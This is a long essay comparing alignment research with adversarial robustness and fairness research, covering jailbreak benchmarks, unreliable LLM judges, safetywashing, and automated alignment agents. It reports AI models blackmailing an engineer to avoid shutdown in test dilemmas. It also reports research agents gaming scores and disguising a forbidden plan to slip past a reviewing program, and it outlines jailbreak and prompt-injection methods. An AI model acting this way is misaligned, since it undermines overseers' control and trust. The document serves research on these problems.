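Alignment's share of the main tracks is hard to estimate. Stanford HAI's figure of about 8% for "responsible AI" papers could overstate or understate it. The figure includes many papers on fairness, privacy and ordinary attackers that have nothing to do with alignment, but it may leave out papers on training chatbots with human ratings, which many authors call alignment.

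Machine learning conferences do accept such papers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how researchers grade chatbots' answers, cites papers on jailbreaks and safeguards from NeurIPS 2024, ICLR 2025, ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026. Many reviewers must have approved them, though a few papers from one reference list are not enough to estimate a share.

Conference counts also miss some alignment research. Anthropic, for example, publishes studies on its own Alignment Science Blog, which does not require conference peer review. Most of the landmark papers on adversarial examples appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so main-track counts captured more of that field than they do of alignment.

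None of the three conferences gives alignment, robustness or fairness its own subject area, so by this measure alignment is not behind the other two.

Researchers grouped these subjects together before chatbots became popular. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness and alignment under the heading "ML safety", which they defined as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. The four researchers included Carlini, who had broken dozens of robustness defenses, and John Schulman of OpenAI. They called for new benchmarks but advised robustness researchers not to focus too heavily on any one simplified version of their problem.

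### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Robustness and alignment overlap most in research on jailbreaks. Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, let researchers compare attacks and defenses. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

HarmBench has a test set of 400 harmful requests, sorted into categories, and includes an LLM judge, a language model that classifies each answer as harmful or not. Mantas Mazeika led the HarmBench team, which included several researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group.

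JailbreakBench grew directly out of research on image classifiers. Its twelve authors include Croce, Andriushchenko and others who had built RobustBench, and Tramèr, who led the team that broke thirteen defenses in 2020. They reused the idea of a public leaderboard and called their project an "open robustness benchmark".

HarmBench was still in use in 2026. *A Coin Flip for Safety* chose it partly because the robustness community knew it well, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cited it as an example of a public jailbreak benchmark. But continued use does not show that anyone maintains a benchmark. Fairness researchers used the Adult dataset for decades after the census survey it came from. A list of requests can remain useful in the same way, but a leaderboard goes out of date once people stop adding new models and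 attacks.

Alignment researchers have many other tests. Chen and colleagues assembled three to five benchmarks for each of ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). They kept one more benchmark in reserve for each kind. Shared benchmarks are the sign of mainstream status that alignment most clearly shows. But because it has so many tests and no single agreed score, the field as a whole looks more like fairness than robustness.

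### Do safety scores measure safety?

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, an AI company can present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and measured how many safety benchmarks allow it.

They first needed a measure of general capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
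2. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores.
4. They ranked the models by this number and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

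In the last step, a correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4 and 3 on a safety test. The correlation is 80%, so someone who knew only the capability ranking could predict most of the safety ranking.

The table gives some of the results. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number means a safer model.

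| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognizing right and wrong | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | HarmBench, with three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
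| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not agreeing with users just to please them | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a company could raise its score on them by training a larger model. The negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse. For example, they were more likely to flatter users.

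BBQ scores can easily mislead. Scores on the version of its questions that supplies the missing facts had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ presented that version as a comparison for the ambiguous one, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and other developers had reported scores on it as a safety result.

HarmBench did well in the study because a developer could not raise a model's score on it just by making the model more capable. At least four of Ren's co-authors, including Mazeika, had helped to build HarmBench, but anyone can repeat the calculation. The result was similar for attacks on image classifiers, where the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under projected gradient descent was −41.8%, so the robustness researchers were at least competing on something other than general ability.

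Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a test good, because a test that measured nothing in particular would also have one. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. A high correlation is also less of a problem when researchers compare several training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers rarely keep up such practices. Early researchers on naturally damaged images used scores that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later ones moved away from them.

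Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, which reasons from broad risks to particular research problems, counterproductive. The correlations offer less support for this claim. Both benchmarks they classified under "alignment" measure which answers people or language models prefer, and neither tests what a model does when nobody is checking. They note that if dangerous failures do persist in more capable models, the current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That would be a reason to build better tests rather than abandon the problem.

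### Can a language model grade the answers?

A chatbot's reply to a harmful request might be a refusal, a vague lecture or real help. Having people classify every reply is too slow and expensive, so researchers usually use an LLM judge.

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Leo Schwinn of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues tested how well these judges do. They attacked four open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests. People rated more than 6,000 of the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions in them would not have worked.

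Four judges, including HarmBench's own, graded a set of 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On average, they did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the requests were not disguised, HarmBench's judge correctly graded only 45% of one model's replies and 58% of another's. Earlier studies had found that judges agreed closely with people, but had not used replies produced under attack.

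Such errors can change which attack appears strongest. Schwinn's team corrected for them with a simple formula:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision,

where precision is the share of the replies marked harmful that really are harmful. Suppose a judge credits attack A with 80 successes out of 100 and attack B with 50. If its precision is 25% for A and 60% for B, the corrected figures are 20 and 30, and B is the stronger attack. Something similar happened in one of the team's own comparisons, where the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

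Consulting several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

The phrase "coin flip" somewhat overstates the problem, because the researchers saved money by having people rate only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to recognize, so the four judges would have done better on a complete set. The study also doesn't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But an attack's reported successes are the replies that a judge marks as harmful, so errors among those replies are enough to distort a ranking.

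These errors are harder to manage than the ones in robustness research. Attacks on image classifiers can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it, whereas an LLM judge can make a model look safer than it is by missing a harmful reply, or more dangerous by flagging a harmless one. If a jailbreak leaderboard copied RobustBench and used each model's lowest score under any attack without checking the judgments, that score could come from the attack that best confused the judge.

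Schwinn's team suggests collecting several replies marked as harmful for each request before counting an attack as successful. They also released a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges graded most reliably, on which average accuracy rose to 70%. But a benchmark limited to requests that are easy to judge may leave out subtler harms. RobustBench accepted a similar limit when it excluded the kinds of defense that AutoAttack could not test properly.

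### Training on the test

A model's score can also improve without a matching change in its behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail him with evidence it finds of his affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious remedy, which was to write many similar dilemmas and train Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models, on examples of an assistant behaving well in them. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

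| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas nearly solved the problem on these tests, but it did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common overall.

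The last row of the table describes training on a different kind of conversation. The user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data and produced the best overall result on a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

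In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through further training.

Robustness researchers had a similar experience with networks they trained only against small changes to pixel values. Kutasov and colleagues' more hopeful finding is that training that did not resemble the test improved behavior more widely. They work for Anthropic, relied partly on the company's own audits, and do not fully understand why some of the methods worked. They also say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm.

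Alignment researchers have proposed several rules of evidence that could serve the same purpose as adaptive attacks in robustness research. Kutasov and colleagues want improvements to hold up on tests unlike the training data. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability, and Schwinn's team wants success rates corrected for judges' mistakes. So far these are only recommendations. In March 2026, the standard practice in jailbreak research was still to count an attack as successful if a judge objected to a single reply, so alignment does not yet meet the fourth sign of mainstream status, agreement on evidence.

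### Agents that climb benchmarks

AI systems have begun to do some of this research. Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce one kind of failure in a small open model. The agents read earlier papers, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. They shared results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

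closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model scores 40% before training and 70% afterward, the closed fraction is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that achieved 0.9, 0.6 and 0 would score zero, although its ordinary average is 0.5, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluation also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

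The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. For each failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in conversations of up to five turns, using Petri, an automated auditing tool designed to provoke bad behavior. The trained models did better in nearly every case. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

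The agents could not use any test examples and had to satisfy several benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways. This may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that training on test-like cases does not generalize. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Several varied tests therefore seem much harder to satisfy by accident than one test, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

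The agents also beat human experts, though the comparison favored the agents. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. For all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the maximum of so many noisy scores exaggerates the result.

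Some agents exploited that noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed forms of cheating that it did not recognize.

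In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that model's score on a Petri audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on that same audit, so the result needs to be confirmed with a different test.

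The agents' methods varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own answers after selecting or producing ones that did not flatter the user. For power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. The agents had mostly adopted the dominant approach in the existing literature, just as RobustBench's top entries had remained variations on adversarial training. When Chen and colleagues required more original ideas for these two failures, the benchmark scores were as good or better, but the audit results improved for power seeking and got worse for sycophancy.

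### Research without a score

Agents can try hundreds of methods only if they have a way to tell which ones worked. Chen and colleagues say that without benchmarks, their agents would have no score to improve. For many questions in alignment, such as what risks future systems will pose, researchers have no such score and have to rely on judgment.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models have that judgment. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 safety research proposals, which ten experienced researchers rated from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the higher-rated one.

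The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models, and even the best result is only narrowly above chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

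The experts also found the task hard, agreeing with one another on only 53% of comparisons before discussion. After discussion, agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgments. The higher figure of 77% applies to the pairs with the clearest differences. "Correct" here means what experienced researchers prefer, and nobody yet knows whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research.

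The contrast between the two studies suggests that automation could favor work that can be scored. Chen and colleagues estimated that one agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, plus the hardware for training the models. One researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200 and produce a single untested idea. In an earlier Anthropic project, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, *automated alignment researchers* worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem had a clear measure of success, and they closed 97% of the measured gap for about $18,000.

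A laboratory with a fixed budget can therefore get far more results on a scored problem than on an unscored one, and conference reviewers can check the numbers quickly. An agent's proposal for forecasting a new kind of failure would still need experts to read it, argue about it and decide whether it was worth pursuing. Unless funders and conferences adjust for this difference, work on scored alignment problems could grow much faster than work on the rest, even if nobody thinks it more important.

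If agents can improve a benchmark score in an afternoon, however, reviewers may stop being impressed by such improvements, and human researchers may move to questions that agents cannot answer. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labor, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best methods. People would still have a lot to check. Three case studies in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research organization Arcadia Impact, describe runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output. Researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions, and the scores that agents were pursuing often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve.

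*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that such mistakes could be catastrophic even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper considers a plan in which companies give agents more and more of their alignment research and use the results to argue that each new generation of AI is safe. Errors that people cannot detect could then convince researchers that a dangerously misaligned system is safe.

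## What do the two precedents predict for alignment, and where might they mislead?

Much of the published advice to alignment researchers comes from people who spent years breaking defenses for image classifiers. They agree that alignment could repeat the mistakes of robustness research but recommend different ways to avoid it.

### Nine thousand papers

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short talk to alignment researchers, Carlini called himself "the ghost of Christmas yet to come" and said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had leveled off by the time he spoke, although in 2020 it had seemed to be rising in a straight line that would have taken it to about 90% by then.

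Carlini also showed how badly researchers still tested their defenses. One defense, published that year at a leading computer security conference, classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that improves accuracy is probably changing the pictures in the wrong direction, so he reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

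Carlini thought alignment researchers would have a harder time than people who test image defenses with gradients. Nobody can write a function that equals 1 when a chatbot explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with such a function, an attacker would have to search through words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

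The count of 9,000 papers is too high as a measure of the effort that went into the small problem of CIFAR-10 robustness at 8/255. Carlini's public list of papers includes attacks, theory and much else, whereas RobustBench lists only 98 robust models for that problem. The record robust accuracy also rose from 44% to 74%, which is a meaningful improvement.

That gain of 30 points is large for a classifier that is attacked only occasionally, but it barely slows down a persistent attacker. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Carlini said that an attacker who sees 70% accuracy will try about four times. If any misclassified picture will do and nobody blocks repeated attempts, an attacker needs an average of 1.8 pictures against the 2018 record holder and 3.8 against the 2024 one. Raising the average to 1,000 would take a robust accuracy of 99.9%. Alignment researchers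 who worry about a single catastrophic failure have reason to share Carlini's concern about repeated attempts.

He advised them to choose problems that are not a "strict superset" of the adversarial example problem. Building a chatbot that never explains how to make a bomb, whatever anyone types, is a superset because its developers have to defeat every attacker. Building a coding assistant that doesn't secretly edit the tests may not be, since an ordinary programmer asking for help isn't trying to make it cheat. This is good advice for choosing a research project, but a company that releases a chatbot to the public has less choice because some users will attack it.

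### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) develops the same warning. Carlini and Tramèr are co-authors, so it isn't an independent opinion. A 2025 workshop version had a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

Researchers studying image classifiers could define a successful attack as a small change that produces a wrong label. Jailbreak researchers have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel, because any text might count as an attack. If a model repeats a harmful paragraph because a user asked it to, this reveals no new weakness. Many researchers also let attackers retrain the model, which would be a trivial way to ruin an image classifier.

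Jailbreaks are harder to defend against than adversarial images because people still write stronger attacks than automated methods do. Adversarial training worked on images because a program could generate something close to the worst case for every picture, and nobody can do that for text.

Evaluating defenses is also difficult. If a defense filters a chatbot's answers with a model similar to the LLM judge that grades them, it could score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that both models miss. A chatbot that refuses every request would score perfectly. And companies often update their models without saying so, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

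Unlearning, the attempt to remove information from a trained model, shows how a problem can become vaguer. Researchers first tried to remove single training records. They could define success exactly, as a model indistinguishable from one trained without the record. Now they also try to remove whole subjects, such as bioweapons, while preserving knowledge of biology, and nobody can define the boundary between the two exactly.

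Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether a paper is meant to expose a real security weakness or to advance scientific understanding. They accept a loosely defined problem in work that exposes a weakness if the harm is clear and immediate. For work that advances understanding, they recommend formal sub-problems on which researchers can measure progress.

One objection is that robustness researchers already tried this with the 8/255 limit. They made measurable progress but learned little about real attackers. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that today's researchers may find their problems harder because they are finally working on the right ones.

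A better sub-problem might come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The goal is often clear, because the agent either sends the attacker's email or doesn't, and researchers can already measure this precisely in some simulated environments. Real attackers also have an obvious motive. But they can write anything, so the full problem is still a superset of the adversarial example problem. Researchers could limit the hidden text to, say, 50 words in a fixed place. They would then have to show that success within the limit helps outside it, which robustness researchers mostly did not do for their own limits.

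### Why complain about scores and ask for a leaderboard?

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the slow progress of robustness research partly on "an extensive focus on optimizing target metrics", but they also call for community leaderboards.

The two positions are consistent because their complaint is about competing on scores without a rigorous common test. RobustBench supplied such a test, and robustness scores became far more trustworthy afterward. A leaderboard can therefore make scores more reliable, but it can't ensure that the target is worth pursuing. Schwinn and colleagues consider the objection that simpler objectives could widen the gap between research and real threats, and a leaderboard would not close that gap.

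A jailbreak leaderboard would also need a reliable judge. Best-of-N, one of the attacks tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes, and the attack will appear to have worked even if the model never gave any real help.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes the opposite view and argues that leaderboards "must give way to systematic stress-tests". He points out that a safety researcher learns less from a 99.9% score than from the 0.1% of cases that failed. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the RobustBench leaderboard ranks each model by its worst result under any known attack, which is a kind of repeated stress test.

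Navaie's evidence about checking is more worrying. None of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but all four were about attacks or robustness. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. He is now working on a larger study with a second coder. If it finds the same thing, alignment lacks the outside critics who exposed so many false claims about image defenses.

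Schwinn and colleagues promised a retrospective but do not appear to have published one by December 2026. Schwinn's group did audit LLM judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, using attacks from *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared software toolbox for testing language models. ICML accepted the audit in 2026, according to the reference list of *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026). The acceptance, like the 2018 award to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, suggests that reviewers will accept criticism of a young field's evidence, but it does not show that other researchers will change their methods in response.

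### Might language models be easier to defend?

Some researchers think these warnings are too gloomy because newer language models are generally harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack, but reply that companies have mostly made ordinary attacks less likely to succeed, and that determined attackers can still get harmful answers from most models.

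That reply holds for a catastrophe that needs only one successful attack, but making attacks harder is still valuable in other cases. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares machine learning with operating systems. Most operating systems almost certainly have serious flaws, but few attackers can find them. If breaking a chatbot took months of expert work, most would-be criminals would give up.

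Layered safeguards might achieve something similar. Suppose a company uses three safeguards and each stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through, but if they all fail on the same inputs, one in ten does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) suggests that shared failures may be common among training methods. It analyzes the ways each method is prone to fail and finds that several inexpensive methods, including training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, share almost all of them. Methods with fewer shared failures are more expensive or reduce performance more, so competing companies may avoid them. The paper argues from plausible failures and does not measure how often they coincide.

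Rando and colleagues add that complicated and secret safeguards are difficult for outsiders to test. A company can still watch for attacks and repair weaknesses as it finds them. NIST calls this approach "continuous monitor and update" and cites a mathematical proof by Vassilev (2026) as support. But repairs come after the failure, which is too late if the failure is irreversible.

Text may also give defenders an advantage that images did not. Schwinn and colleagues discuss the argument that the pixel changes in an adversarial image mean nothing to a person, while someone who wants instructions for a bomb must somehow get the model to express them. Rando and colleagues consider the related argument that a chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making in every context, whereas an image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label.

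An attacker can get around a simple filter by dividing a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Some newer defenses look for signs of harmful content inside the network, but Rando and colleagues note that the detectors Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 worked in a similar way. Carlini allowed that text might be easier to defend than images, because a thousand-word prompt offers far fewer possibilities than a picture of a million numbers. He was more concerned that researchers would not be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

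### The lesson from fairness

Robustness researchers agreed on what a correct answer was, but fairness researchers did not, and alignment looks more like fairness in this respect. Better measurement will not settle whose wishes should count most when, for example, a user asks a chatbot for a persuasive leaflet about a local election. The user wants the leaflet to be one-sided, the company that runs the chatbot may want it to be balanced, and the people who read it want it to be accurate.

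Fairness researchers responded to such conflicts with many metrics and a separate conference. AI safety and AI ethics have already split in a similar way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two arguments that keep the groups apart. Some ethics researchers think that work on hypothetical catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Some engineers answer that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

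Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by examining who writes papers together:

1. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and FAccT.
2. They selected 6,442 relevant papers using lists of safety and ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model.
3. They classed papers as safety, ethics or mixed according to whose keywords they matched, and classed the authors from their papers.
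4. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection.

In a network of safety and ethics authors, 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same group. Five or fewer links connected only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were shuffled at random.

The divide is real but less complete than the headline figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall structure. Their study counts robustness as well as alignment as "safety", and co-authorship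 does not show who reads or cites whom.

One proposal is to create joint conference tracks and shared benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups equally. A shared benchmark would reveal any conflict between the two goals, but people would still have to decide how to trade one against the other.

Alignment researchers have also started their own venues. The opening speaker in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) reported over 300 registrations, the most since the series began two and a half years earlier. Fairness papers kept their share of NeurIPS after FAccT began, so a separate venue would not necessarily draw alignment papers away from the main tracks. More likely, technical papers will stay there while arguments about whose goals an AI should serve go elsewhere.

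### Failures without an attacker

The most important difference from robustness research is that an AI system might cause harm without anyone attacking it. Carlini answered this objection in his talk. He argued that attackers look for the worst case, so if they cannot make a model deceive its user, the model will not do so by chance either.

His argument requires an attacker who could produce every situation in which the failure might occur. Real testers can't do that, so finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists. A model might also behave well only during tests, so Navaie warns that a pass could be a sign of deception.

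The argument also works in only one direction. Resisting every attack would be enough to prevent accidental failures, but it may be much more than developers need, because a failure that takes an expert attacker a week to produce may never happen in normal use.

However, training can create something close to an attacker. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. Training changes the chatbot to raise those predictions, so the chatbot can learn to give bad answers that the reward model overrates, much as gradient descent finds pictures that a classifier mislabels. FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk of such exploitation as high for training with a reward model and low to medium for training a model to imitate people.

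FAR.AI's researchers tested whether superhuman ability protects a system. They trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The researchers recommend looking for alignment methods that still work when some components can be fooled. In 2023 they gave a subjective estimate of 20% for the chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society.

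Protecting a model from attackers and giving it good aims can conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that follows its user's wishes will also do so when the user is a criminal. The paper suggests that robustness research is a promising way to reduce this conflict. Robustness may therefore matter to alignment even if it doesn't address the model's aims.

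### Company research and a faster pace

Robustness researchers who wanted a verified place on RobustBench had to hand over their models. The companies that build the most capable language models usually keep them private and do much of the research on them. Schwinn's team excluded such models from their audit of judges. Companies can change or withdraw them without notice, and the team found that accounts were often suspended for submitting harmful requests for grading. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment in which Chen and colleagues used one Claude model to train an unfinished version of another, because only Anthropic has that version.

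Main-track reviewers may therefore have less influence over alignment than they had over robustness. A company can act on an internal result that no conference would accept, or ignore a published one. But the company's researchers can test a complete product with all its safeguards, which academic robustness researchers rarely did.

Alignment research can also move much faster. Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 150 scored methods for a typical failure in two days or less. If competition on a score leads to small variations on one idea, that could happen within a week instead of over several years.

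Faster experiments don't guarantee faster correction. Robustness researchers took about three years to get from breaking ten detectors in 2017 to having a standard test in 2020, and companies would release several generations of language models in that time. Schwinn and colleagues take seriously the objection that the field moves too quickly for careful standards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that agents may make different mistakes from people, and that a large body of their results could contain related errors that are hard to spot.

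Progress will also be uneven. Chen and colleagues' agents relied on short training runs, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on those failures will fall behind progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### What can two successes show?

Robustness and fairness make good precedents because both entered the main conference tracks, but looking only at successes makes it hard to tell what caused them. Both subjects had small shared datasets and striking demonstrations, which would not explain their success if dozens of forgotten subjects had them too.

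The best available comparison is with earlier work on spam filters and fairness, which included theorems but got little attention at the main conferences. A proper test would need a list of concerns researchers raised at NeurIPS around 2010, including those that disappeared, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

The selection problem is less serious for questions about what happened after the two subjects were accepted, because they were chosen as precedents for being accepted, not for what followed, such as researchers chasing small gains. Still, two cases are very few. If only 30% of established subjects developed a certain problem, two unrelated subjects would both develop it 9% of the time. Robustness and fairness were also related, since they grew up at the same conferences during the same boom in deep learning.

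### Predictions for alignment

The two histories are still specific enough to suggest predictions that researchers could check by the end of 2029:

1. Most jailbreak and prompt injection defenses that the main tracks accept in 2027 will lose at least half of their reported protection under adaptive attacks. The evidence against this would be a study that chose ten or more of these defenses in advance, let skilled people attack them, and found most of them close to their published scores. Given how often image defenses failed, this is the safest of the predictions.
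2. If a jailbreak leaderboard relies on a single LLM judge and does not correct for its errors, its order will change substantially once people check the answers. It would count against this if the top ten stayed in nearly the same order.
3. On any alignment benchmark that stays popular for three years, most of the leading methods will be variants of one training approach. A series of records set by clearly different approaches would suggest that alignment had escaped the pattern of RobustBench.
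4. No single test will appear in more than half of the main-track papers on alignment. If one does, alignment will have followed robustness more closely than fairness.
5. A repeat of Roytburg and Miller's study will still find that more than three quarters of the links join authors from the same group. A fall below 60% would mean that the divide had narrowed much faster than the history of fairness suggests.
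6. If attackers really do reveal the worst case, models that hold up better against experts should also misbehave less in ordinary use. The clearest evidence against this would be a model that experts could hardly ever jailbreak but that still deceived its users or sabotaged their work when nobody was attacking it.
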